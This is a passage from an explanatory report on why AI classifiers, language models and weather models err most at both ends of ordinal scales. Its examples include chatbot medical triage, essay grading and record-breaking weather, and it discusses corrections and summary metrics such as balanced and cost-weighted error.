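| Cut-offs that maximise the average | 31% | 78% | 74% | 55% |

In 1,000 cases, the move means the system gets 48 more of the 100 cases at the ends wrong and 168 more of the 900 in the middle right. The scores are as informative as before, so optimising the average alone created the inverted U. An evaluator who tests the system on equal numbers of cases from each level will find an accuracy of 55%, well below what the simpler rule would have achieved.

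Standard training can produce these cut-offs without a developer choosing them. It teaches a classifier to estimate how probable each label is for a given input, and that probability depends partly on how common the label is. Picking the most probable label therefore has the same effect as using the moved cut-offs.

How far they move depends on how common each level is and how noisy the information is. In this example, the pull towards common levels cancels the advantage of the ends when each end level makes up about 18% of cases. If the end levels are rarer than that, accuracy is lower at the ends than in the middle. Better information weakens the pull. With half the noise and the 5/45/45/5 mix, accuracy would be 84% at the ends and 94% in the middle.

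An evaluator can test whether the cut-offs are the problem by checking how well the system ranks cases. In the example, a random level 4 case scores higher than a random level 3 case 88% of the time, wherever the cut-offs are. If a system ranks cases well but gets few of the extreme ones right, its cut-offs are probably in the wrong place. Yamin and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-5-mini for probabilities.

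Lowering all three midpoint cut-offs by half a level would make the system lean towards urgency throughout, and accuracy would be 50%, 45%, 45% and 95% from the lowest level to the highest. That pattern resembles the psychiatric results of Weilnhammer and colleagues, where nearly all the errors were over-triage, more than it resembles ChatGPT Health's curve. Cut-offs alone can produce an inverted U only if the outer two have moved apart.

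Moving the cut-offs back is easy, but someone has to decide how much worse an error at the ends is. If it counts nine times as much as an error in the middle, the best cut-offs in the example return to the midpoints. If a missed emergency counts 100 times as much as any other mistake, the last cut-off drops to about 2.63. The system then catches 99% of emergencies but also sends 73% of level 3 patients to the emergency department.

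### Correcting for common labels

A classifier with many labels gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and picks the label with the highest score, so it has no single row of cut-offs to move. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, instead adjust the scores by subtracting from each the natural logarithm of the label's frequency in the training data. In the four-level example, this adds 3.0 to the score of level 1 and 0.8 to the score of level 2. The difference of 2.2 moves the cut-off from 0.71 back to 1.5.

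The basic correction was already old for two-way classification. Menon and colleagues show that, given correct probabilities, it produces the best possible rule for balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on each label, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. Under that measure, the right answer is the label that makes the input most likely, regardless of how common that label is. A neural network's probabilities are often wrong, so they also let the strength of the correction vary. The same correction can instead be built into the training loss.

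Their experiments from that time used a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The plain adjustment reduced balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6%, and the adjustment at its best strength reduced it to 19.1%. On the equivalent version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, balanced error fell only from 61.6% to 58.2%. A preference for common labels causes some of the errors on such data, but most of the errors on CIFAR-100 had other causes.

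The gain on rare classes comes with a loss on common ones. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compared two methods on CIFAR-100. A model that saw rare classes more often during training got 18.2% right on the rarest classes and 64.3% on the most common. With logit adjustment instead, the figures were 26.1% and 62.4%, and overall accuracy was slightly higher. With both methods together, accuracy on the common classes dropped to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell below that of either method alone. Menon and colleagues had warned against a similar mistake, making their adjustment both during and after training, which corrects for the same imbalance twice.

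Nobody outside a chatbot's developer knows how often each level of urgency came up in training, and the developer may not know either. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes contextual calibration, which doesn't require this information. The evaluator keeps the instructions and the list of labels but replaces the text to be judged with "N/A". The probabilities that the model then assigns to the labels show its built-in preference, and the evaluator can correct the real answers for it. The evaluator repeats the query for every order of the labels, because a model may favour a label's position in the list instead of its meaning. If a product returns only a letter, an evaluator would have to send the "N/A" query many times and count the letters. Even then, the model's preference may differ when it is given a full medical history.

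A small set of cases with known answers allows a more direct correction. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) treats a language model's rating as a noisy measurement and fits five parameters to it. One, the offset, moves all the answers up or down the scale. Another, the gain, stretches answers that are too close together or pulls in answers that are too spread out. Trusting the model less can't make these corrections, because mixing its answer with the general frequencies never moves probability from one level to its neighbour.

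The researchers tested the method on star ratings of Amazon reviews and on the sentiment of transcribed video clips, using four open language models. They measured log loss, which penalizes giving the correct answer a low probability. With 5 to 100 labelled examples, the method had the lowest log loss in 76 of 80 comparisons with other methods. With 500 to 2,000 examples, a more flexible method did better.

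Wang and colleagues' data also show that language models don't always err towards the middle. They cite a 2026 audit in which models rating clinical material did drift that way. But on the video clips, their main model, Qwen2.5 7B, tended to give ratings further from neutral than the true ones, so the correction had to move its answers towards neutral. Even well-calibrated probabilities reflect how common each level is, so a hospital that used such a correction would still have to set its cut-offs according to the harm each kind of error would do.

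### Forecasts that shrink towards the mean

Some systems predict a number instead of choosing a level, and their forecasts have a similar weakness. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive it for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear forecast by minimising squared error. If the predictors and the outcome are jointly normal, the least-squares forecast is the best one possible by that measure, and the average prediction for cases whose true value is y is

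μ + R²(y − μ)

Here μ is the mean outcome and R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. If R² = 0.6, cases two standard deviations above the mean get forecasts that average 1.2 standard deviations above it, and cases two below get forecasts that average 1.2 below. On average, these forecasts are too close to the mean by 0.8 standard deviations. The error is 0.4 for cases one standard deviation from the mean and zero for cases at the mean.

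If an evaluator counts a forecast as correct when it falls within half a standard deviation of the true value, about 69% of forecasts are correct for cases at the mean and 27% for cases two standard deviations away. The forecaster hasn't made a mistake. When the available information explains only part of the outcome, some of what looks extreme in a case is chance, so the best forecast is closer to the mean. These forecasts are right on average, since cases forecast at 1.2 standard deviations above the mean have an average outcome of 1.2.

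Lee and Chen propose a correction that makes predictions match the true values on average at every point of the scale. In the example, this means dividing each forecast's distance from the mean by 0.6. The share of correct forecasts becomes 46% everywhere, which is higher than before at the ends but lower near the mean. The average squared error rises from 0.40 to 0.67 of the outcome's variance. More informative predictors would raise R² and improve forecasts across the whole scale.

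Noise in the inputs pulls predictions toward the average even when extreme cases are plentiful. Ting (2025) examines this effect in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*. If the true inputs have a spread of s and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, a linear model's predictions keep 1/(1 + (e/s)²) of their proper range. The range shrinks by about 1% when the spread is ten times the error, 10% when it is three times the error, and 50% when the two are equal.

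Ting then trained a small neural network on 1,000 examples of the rule y = 2x, with noise added to x. The true values of x were spread evenly between −5 and 5, so extreme cases were as common as middling ones. The network's predictions still shrank as much as the formula predicts. More data, better labels or a more complex model would not have helped. The paper's correction estimates the true inputs along with the network's parameters. It requires knowing the amount of noise, and an estimate of that usually exists for telescope measurements but not for a patient's description of chest pain. The correction works best when the error is less than about half the spread of the data.

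Large language models behave similarly when they estimate quantities. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models tasks borrowed from experiments on human perception, such as judging the ratio of two line lengths or the duration of a conversation. In one line experiment, Llama-4 Maverick's answers were biased towards the centre of the range, as people's answers are. A weighted average of the actual length and a fixed prior expectation described the model's answers well.

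A model that drifts towards any anchor would produce the same line without weighing evidence, so the researchers tested for weighing by changing the conditions, for example by blurring the images, and checking whether the weight on the prior expectation increased. Very accurate models showed little pull towards the centre to begin with. The expectation can also come from the prompt. The models could see the earlier items and their own answers, and Ma and colleagues attribute the effect to this history.

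Their method suggests a way to check whether weak information causes the inverted U in any system that has one. If it does, the answers should move towards the ends of the scale when each case includes more information, and towards the middle when it includes less. In the triage test, adding laboratory results and vital signs greatly improved the advice on mild complaints but not on emergencies. Weak information may therefore explain the lower end of ChatGPT Health's curve, but there is no sign that it explains the upper end.

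### Too few examples of the extremes

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested scarce training data as the explanation but did not test it. The idea came from one of the journal's reviewers, who thought the errors probably reflected the distribution of the training data. The team then added a sentence to the article saying that the pattern potentially reflects too few clinical extremes in that data. Testing this directly would have required access to the data or the ability to retrain the model.

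Having few training examples of a label can hurt a model's accuracy in two ways. It lowers the probability the model gives that label from the start, which is the cut-off problem again and is easy to fix. It can also prevent the model from learning what such cases look like, and changing the cut-offs doesn't fix that. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) explains that logit adjustment assumes the cases under a given label look the same in training as in use. That assumption tends to fail when a label has only a handful of training examples, because new cases differ too much from those few.

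Limited data also strengthens the pull towards common answers. According to *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025), a paper on poverty maps made from satellite images, a model that minimises error on noisy or limited data will shift its predictions towards the denser regions of the training data. Those regions need not be in the middle of the scale. If most of the medical questions in a training set came from people with colds, the model would be pulled towards advising people to stay at home. For scarcity to explain both ends of ChatGPT Health's curve, mild complaints as well as emergencies would have to be rare in its training data. That is possible, since textbooks and journals give more space to illnesses that need treatment, but nobody has shown it.

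A general shortage of extreme cases doesn't explain the pattern of errors very well. If it were the main cause, ChatGPT Health should have done worse on textbook emergencies too. But it correctly handled every case of aortic dissection, which is far rarer than the asthma attacks that made up most of the missed emergencies. How often an illness appears in training text may differ from how often people have it, though.

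A developer could settle the question by adding training examples of severe asthma but not of other emergencies, then testing the model on new cases of both. If accuracy improved only for asthma, the model had lacked knowledge of that illness. An improvement across all emergencies would suggest that the extra examples had probably just made the model more likely to choose the top level, which moving the cut-offs would have achieved with less work. Outsiders can compare accuracy on common and rare illnesses that call for the same urgency, though they have to guess which ones were rare in training. If missing knowledge is the problem, developers can fix it by adding more examples of the kinds of case the model gets wrong.

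### Extreme cases that look ordinary

Some emergencies are hard to recognise however many examples a model has seen. In the four-level example with its original cut-offs, suppose that half of the level 4 cases are obvious emergencies that score around 4, and the other half are disguised emergencies that score around 3, as level 3 cases do. The system catches 80% of the obvious emergencies and 20% of the disguised ones, so its accuracy at level 4 is 50%. No cut-off can separate the disguised emergencies from level 3 cases, because the two groups have the same scores. Lowering the last cut-off to 2.5 would catch 80% of the disguised emergencies, but it would also send 80% of the level 3 patients to the emergency department.

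Medical Economics quotes Ramaswamy as saying that ChatGPT Health performed poorly where "the danger is not immediately obvious". But its answers often included the warning sign before giving the milder advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested in their reply to the reviewers that the system would recommend emergency care for asthma only once the danger was undeniable. If so, the problem was that its threshold for recommending emergency care was too high, not that the signs were hidden from it.

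The answer format may also lead a model to make a recommendation that doesn't reflect what it recognised in the case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite follow-up work on open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. In that work, internal features linked to medical content were active while the models processed the case but inactive when they chose a letter as their answer.

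An evaluator can tell a high threshold from a disguised case by making one patient slightly worse in each version, for example by lowering their oxygen or having them speak in shorter sentences. If the advice changes later than physicians think it should, the threshold is too high. If the advice doesn't change at all in response to a sign that physicians rely on, the system isn't using that sign. Physicians who haven't seen the reference answers can also rate how obvious each emergency is, so that accuracy can be reported separately for obvious and disguised ones. When cases look alike on the available facts, only more information can distinguish them. A chatbot that is allowed to ask questions could ask for a peak flow reading or whether the inhaler is still helping.

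### Disputed labels

Finally, the system may be right and the reference answer wrong. Even a few labelling errors can produce an inverted U when extreme cases are rare. In the 5/45/45/5 mix, for example, reviewers might label 5% of level 2 cases as level 1 and 5% of level 1 cases as level 2, with the same errors at the other end. Correctly labelled level 1 cases would then make up 4.75% of all cases, and level 2 cases mislabelled as level 1 would make up 2.25%. A perfect system would therefore score only 68% on the cases labelled level 1. It would score 99% on those labelled level 2, because very few of them are mislabelled.

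This applies to tests that sample cases in their natural proportions. The triage study did not, but it had so few scenarios at each end of the scale that one questionable reference answer could change the shape of the curve. The reference answers for the rectal bleeding and asthma scenarios are both debatable, and those two scenarios produced 59 of the 116 errors at the two ends.

Errors in test labels do more harm here than random errors in training labels. Ting notes that random training errors average out over many examples and don't shift a model's predictions in either direction. A shared labeling convention, such as always sending a certain complaint to a doctor, doesn't average out in training or test labels.

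Agreement among the physicians who set the labels protects only weakly against this, particularly when they work from the same guidelines. A better check is to have an independent panel label the cases without seeing the original labels or the system's answers. If accuracy at the ends rises to match the middle under the panel's labels, the original labels were the cause. The fix is to correct them, or to accept either of two adjacent levels where the panel remains divided. The panel should review a sample of the cases counted as correct along with those counted as wrong, because reviewing only apparent errors can only raise the system's score.

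## Does the same pattern appear outside medical triage?

Noisy information, doubtful labels and a pull towards common answers can affect any system that places cases on a scale, so ChatGPT Health is unlikely to be the only one that does worst at both ends. Results from essay grading and weather forecasting support the claim that some models do worst at both ends of an outcome scale. When researchers instead sort cases by how rare, long or difficult they are, the weakness tends to be at one end only. In 2026 some commentators presented the inverted U as a general law of language models and agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks), but these results support a narrower claim.

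### The claim about agents

The AI commentator Nate B. Jones claimed in a podcast episode of 18 March 2026 that the same pattern appears outside medical triage. According to the summary in *ChatGPT Health Identified Respiratory Failure. Then It Said Wait* (2026), he argued that language models do best on routine cases and worst at the extremes of the distribution, so an accuracy of 87% could hide dangerous failures on cases such as altered duplicate invoices. In the newsletter version, which Alex (2026) summarises in *A Single Sentence from a Family Member Shifted an AI Diagnosis 12x*, Jones says the triage failures extend to every agent that companies are deploying, including those for insurance claims, compliance checks, customer service and procurement.

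The triage study is the only evidence the episode summary gives for the curve. The summary includes no test results for invoices or fraud and no source for the 87%. The claim about all agents is therefore based on one health product, whose errors at the urgent end came from two patients.

Vendors repeated the idea, including MindStudio, which sells software for building agents. Its article *What Is the Inverted U Failure Pattern in AI Agents?* calls the pattern structural and impossible to eliminate, because routine examples dominate both training and testing. The article cites no study that measured the curve, and its numbers are illustrations, such as a customer service agent that handles 900 routine inquiries perfectly and 100 unusual ones badly. It also describes performance that falls as tasks get more complex, from reliable on simple tasks to solid on moderately complex ones and poor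 on complex, high-stakes ones. In an inverted U, agents would do badly on the simplest tasks too.

The confusion comes from equating the middle of the distribution with the middle of the scale. A case can be too rare for a model to have learned, but hardly too common. If a model makes more errors on rarer cases, its accuracy will form an inverted U only on scales where the common cases lie in the middle.

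### Essay grades and quality ratings

Grading resembles triage more than most tasks do, because a language model has to place each text on a short scale from worst to best, and human graders give middling scores most often. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared automatic judges with people on six traits of writing, including grammar, syntax and cohesion. Individual human raters used levels 4 and 5 for 25.4% of their ratings. Each of the five judges built on Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed options, used those levels for at most 9.3% of its ratings on any trait.

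Human raters also disagree with each other, so some compression is normal. Predicting one rater's level from the other's over 3,096 ordered pairs of ratings gave a slope of 0.50, so when one rater's level was two higher, the other's was one higher on average. The automatic judges compressed the scale more. The two human raters were within one level of each other 98.2% of the time, while one Jev judge was that close to the reference label only 64.3% of the time.

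A judge that compresses the scale can still be accurate at one end if its scores are also shifted up or down. Another Jev judge scored essays 0.92 of a level below the human mean on average. Suppose a judge halves each essay's distance from level 3 and then subtracts 0.9. An essay that deserves a 1 gets 1.1, because the downward shift nearly cancels the compression at the bottom, but one that deserves a 5 gets 3.1, so the judge's errors would be largest on the best essays.

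Other models err by being too generous. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models rated chatbot responses one at a time, ten times each. The scores clustered in a narrow, favourable range, apparently because most responses look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with. At least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score for the same response. A judge like this will have the most trouble recognising bad answers.

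*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) tested open models on three collections of essays. The stronger models agreed moderately well with people on overall scores, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.6 out of 1. Some of the disagreement came from models scoring consistently too high or too low, a bias that a developer can measure on human-graded essays and subtract. Very small sets of essays were often enough to measure it for surface features of writing, but higher-order traits typically needed much larger sets. If a model's scores also bunch toward the middle, subtracting a constant won't spread them out, so the corrected model could still score the worst essays too high and the best too low.

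*MADRAG* (2026) tested several versions of a grading system on essay traits to which at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest possible score. Having models debate the score helped a little. Letting the system look up reference material before grading helped considerably more, as would be expected if weak information causes part of the compression. The test probably makes the problem look larger than it is, because it counted the extreme score as correct even where the other rater may have given a milder one.

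According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), nearly all earlier evidence of compression came from summaries, dialogue and similar text, where a wrong score harms nobody. The paper tested for compression on clinical rating scales, where a doctor might act on the score. Across all these studies, scores cluster often enough to count as a common fault of language-model judges. Where they cluster varies by model and task, and that determines which texts a judge gets wrong.

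### Record heat, cold and wind

Weather forecasting offers a far larger test. Extreme heat and extreme cold are both rare, and forecasters can compare every prediction with what happened. AI weather models learn how the atmosphere develops from decades of past weather, whereas physics-based models calculate it using equations. These AI models aren't language models, so their results can show how widespread the pattern is in machine learning but not how chatbots behave.

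*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It counts a value as a record if it was more extreme than any value at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places during the same event.

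On average over all land in 2020, every AI model except Pangu-Weather forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three were better on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI forecasts were generally too cool during record heat and too warm during record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Plotted against temperature, their error forms a U shape, high at both extremes.

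Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to go beyond what they saw in training, as if forecasts for each place had a soft cap. A less worrying explanation is that all three models issue a single forecast trained to be close on average, which pulls their forecasts towards the mean. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, note that this pull alone can make errors grow with the size of the record, so the growing error isn't enough to tell whether the models can extrapolate. HRES calculates one physically possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it predicts extremes more readily, including on days when none occurs.

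Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of mistake for 2022. Aurora, the AI model with the fewest false alarms, differed from HRES as follows:

| Type of record | HRES: records missed | HRES: forecast records that didn't happen | Aurora: records missed | Aurora: forecast records that didn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
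| Heat | 46.9% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 29.4% |
| Cold | 48.7% | 45.7% | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Wind | 62.3% | 62.1% | 90.2% | 36.0% |

HRES predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and Aurora about 0.4 times as many. Which model scores better depends on how the score weighs these errors. HRES generally scored better when Biegert and colleagues counted only the occasions when a record was broken. At longer lead times, it scored worse than all three AI models when the score also counted false alarms and penalised them three times as heavily as misses of the same size.

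They then measured separately how well each model distinguished likely records from unlikely ones and how well its forecasts matched the actual level of risk. The models were similar on the first measure, though Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest. Most of the difference between HRES and the AI models came from the second. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had already found that AI forecasts often contain more information about extremes than HRES forecasts after both receive the same statistical correction. This pattern resembles GPT-5-mini's threshold problem in triage.

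Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts for the same moment. An ensemble can give a record a 20% chance even if its average forecast stays below the record, so shrinkage of the average no longer hides the risk of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). For forecasts three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's score by 23% for the hottest tenth of conditions and by 24% for records, so its advantage was no smaller for records.

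The AI ensembles also missed fewer records outright. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2's 64 forecasts. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores than the AI models. WeatherNext 2 forecast heat records about as often as they occurred.

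Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested cold and wind. In two-day-ahead forecasts, all four AI ensembles scored better than ECMWF's on heat and cold records. On wind, three did 16–19% better, but the fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, did 29% worse. The score covers days with and without records, so a model can improve it without forecasting the records themselves any better. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records came from giving less probability to records that didn't happen. For cold that beat the old record by a wide margin, its gain came from the events themselves, on which its error score was about half of ECMWF's.

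Both studies found that the choice of reference data can change the ranking. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, with the starting conditions of its operational forecasts. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the starting conditions contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models' clear advantage disappeared at some lead times when the researchers checked the forecasts against ERA5, but returned when they used temperature measurements from 5,778 weather stations. About half of the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast, partly because a forecast for a square about 28 kilometres wide can miss a local peak.

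The inverted U still holds for AI models that issue a single temperature forecast, but these results don't support a general rule that AI weather models fail on extremes. The newer ensembles mostly outperform the physics-based one on record heat and cold. The results for wind are less clear, and the wind tests covered only high speeds, so they couldn't have shown whether the models also do poorly at low speeds.

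### Hurricanes

Tropical cyclones such as hurricanes take up only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). AI models still predict hurricane tracks very well, so rarity alone does not make them fail.

Through 6 September of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports these figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. The model only matched the official forecasts on intensity, the strength of a storm's winds. The center's own verification report for the 2025 season shows a smaller lead for DeepMind, with slightly better tracks at short range.

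Chalumeau and colleagues compared FGN, the DeepMind design behind WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble on the 2025 storms. Of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave a higher probability to the actual position for about 90%. Its overall advantage was larger around cyclones than across the globe, so a worldwide average would have understated its skill on these rare events. But it underestimated the strongest winds in forecasts for the first several days, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

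ECMWF's own AI model had the same weakness in a more severe form. In 2025 it forecast tracks better than the centre's physics-based model but "basically" showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut its intensity errors to about a third in tests on the 2025 storms. Because the correction was simple, most of the error was very probably systematic underestimation.

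DeepMind's dedicated cyclone model may do better because of its training data. Many AI weather models learn from ERA5, which underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company also trained its cyclone model on expert records of nearly 5,000 historical storms. For storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the storm records, but it shows that AI models don't have to be poor at forecasting storm strength.

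The most dangerous storms can still be the hardest to forecast. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping forecasters predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before it struck Jamaica in 2025. But the National Hurricane Center found that its official forecasts over that season predicted rapid intensification better than the models available to its forecasters. Average track error also hides how much a model's forecasts change from one run to the next. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, which is a problem for officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

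### Rare facts, long tasks and easy questions

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues found that language models of the time were more likely to answer a factual question correctly when more of their training documents covered the fact. Accuracy was lowest for facts that few documents mentioned, with no similar drop for very common facts.

AI models also tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ranks a set of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. Newer models manage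 far longer tasks. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that can only move in one direction as tasks get longer, so the time horizon by itself cannot reveal an inverted U, in which a model also fails on very short tasks. An evaluator who suspected this pattern would have to look at the success rate for each range of lengths.

Models do fail on easy questions. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) sorted questions by how hard people find them. Models of that period generally did better on easier questions, but they made some errors at every level of difficulty. A user couldn't safely assume that if a model solved a hard problem, it would also solve a simple one. This is closer to Jones's claim than the other results on difficulty, but accuracy still fell as questions got harder instead of peaking in the middle.

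Accuracy has followed a U rather than an inverted U across positions in a long text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) moved the passage containing the answer to different places in a model's input. The models of the time used it best near the beginning or the end and worst in the middle, much as people in the tone experiments named the lowest and highest tones best. A preference for typical answers would not produce an inverted U here, because position isn't a scale of possible answers.

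### Where both ends are weak

The pattern depends on what the evaluator puts on the horizontal axis:

| Axis | Where models have been weak |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Both ends for ChatGPT Health; other places for other chatbots |
| Quality of an essay or answer | Both ends if scores gather in the middle; one end if they gather high or low |
| Temperature | Both ends for single AI forecasts; much less so for AI ensembles |
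| Hurricane strength | Strong storms, for several AI models |
| How widely training documents cover a fact | Rare facts |
| Length or difficulty of a task | Long or hard tasks, with some errors on easy ones |
| Position in a long text | The middle, in older models |

Models have been found to do worse at both extremes only when the possible answers form a scale, so that a model can hedge by choosing an answer in the middle. A business agent may face such a scale when it estimates the value of an insurance claim, and could overvalue small claims and undervalue large ones. When an agent screens invoices, the common cases are at one end of the scale from genuine to fraudulent, because most invoices are genuine. A pull towards common answers would make this agent miss fraud without making it worse at approving ordinary bills.

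## Which summary numbers show the tail?

Models fail in different places, so an evaluator often can't know in advance which part of a scale to check. Several summary figures can reveal a weak spot anyway, but they measure different kinds of tail: the group a system handles worst, the largest losses, or the bad answers a model gives only occasionally. ChatGPT Health's 480 answers to clear cases, from the January triage test, show how much these figures can differ on the same data.

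### Levels that count equally

An evaluator who doesn't want the common cases to dominate can compute accuracy for each stratum and then take the plain average of those figures. This is the unweighted mean over strata, also called balanced accuracy. For ChatGPT Health's four levels of urgency, it is

(35.2% + 93.0% + 76.9% + 48.4%) / 4 = 63.4%

Average accuracy was 66.2%, close to the unweighted mean of 63.4%. They are close because levels A and D, where the system did badly, made up 40% of the answers and count for half of the unweighted mean. On the invented mix with 2% emergencies and 10% mild complaints, average accuracy would be about 80%, but the unweighted mean would still be 63.4% because it depends only on accuracy at each level.

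A gain at one level can still offset a loss at another. If accuracy on emergencies fell by six points and accuracy at level B rose by six, the unweighted mean would stay the same.

Evaluators can also give each patient equal weight, so that patients with more questions don't count for more. *NPCBench* (2026), a test of advice on a cancer of the upper throat, has 103 questions about 42 cases. Averaging within each case before averaging across cases made little difference there. The models' scores changed by between −2.0 and +0.1 points, and the same model stayed in first place.

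Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the system does worst. For ChatGPT Health it is 35.2%, at level A, where patients should have monitored their symptoms at home. Better results at other levels can't offset a failure at this one, but the measure excludes those levels entirely, so accuracy on emergencies could fall from 48.4% to 36% without changing it. In this test, it also highlights unnecessary doctor's appointments, which are probably the least dangerous errors the system made.

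Worst-group accuracy also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the cases. Splitting each level by whether the message included objective findings lowers it to 4.7%. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' breakdown by medical field, it is 3.1%, which comes entirely from the scenario about rectal bleeding. Some of the drop may be chance, because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. Two systems' worst-group accuracies are therefore comparable only if the evaluator used the same cases and groups for both.

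### Errors with a price

Neither figure reflects how harmful each error is, but cost-weighted error does. To calculate it, the evaluator scores each error by its harm, adds up the scores and divides by the number of test cases. The result estimates the expected harm H from the first section.

ChatGPT Health's answers to clear cases included 43 under-triages and 119 over-triages. If each under-triage counts as 20 points and each over-triage as 1, the total is 43 × 20 + 119 × 1 = 979 points, or 2.04 per answer. Under-triages make up 27% of the errors but 88% of the total points.

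The asthma scenario alone accounts for 28 of the under-triages and 57% of the total penalty. High penalties therefore make the total more sensitive to any doubt about the reference answers. One physician's later judgement suggests that advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours may have been acceptable for that patient. If it was, the total falls from 979 to 419.

Giving all under-triages the same weight is also crude. Eight of the 43 were level B patients whom the system told to monitor at home instead of seeing a doctor within a few weeks, and the calculation counts each of those errors the same as a missed case of ketoacidosis. *ELICITED* (2026) tested triage models on the five-level scale that many emergency departments use and counted under-triages by how many levels too low they were. The models ranked differently depending on which sizes of error were counted, because those that under-triaged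 most often did not always make the largest errors.

Some benchmarks report serious errors separately from the average score, which avoids having to set exactly how much each error should count. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, GPT-5.4 had a higher average score than Grok 3 (66.8% against 60.7%) but also a higher harm rate (47.5% against 33.3%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 72.1%, and a harm rate of 12.8%. In *NPCBench*, the model with the highest average score still made a major error in 14.6% of its answers. Reporting the two figures separately shows that a high score doesn't guarantee safety, but readers still have to decide how many points of average score a lower harm rate is worth.

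### When the ranking depends on the ratio

The penalty assigned to each type of error can decide which of two systems looks better. In Linzmayer and colleagues' results on 527 clear cases, with the models required to answer with a letter, Claude Opus 4.7 over-triaged 7.7% of cases and under-triaged 7.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro over-triaged 18.2% and under-triaged 2.5%. The table gives the total penalty per 100 cases if each over-triage has a penalty of 1.

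| Cost of an under-triage | Opus, letter | Gemini, letter | Opus, free text | Gemini, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 23 |
| 5 | 43 | 31 | 131 | 89 |
| 20 | 150 | 68 | 515 | 337 |

When the models answer with letters, Opus has the lower weighted error total if an under-triage counts less than about 2.3 times as much as an over-triage, and Gemini does above that ratio. In free text, the ranking changes at a ratio of about 0.5, so Gemini is ahead if an under-triage is at least as bad as an over-triage. About half of these cases were emergencies. If ordinary use involves far fewer, under-triages will probably be rarer, and the ranking will change at a higher ratio.

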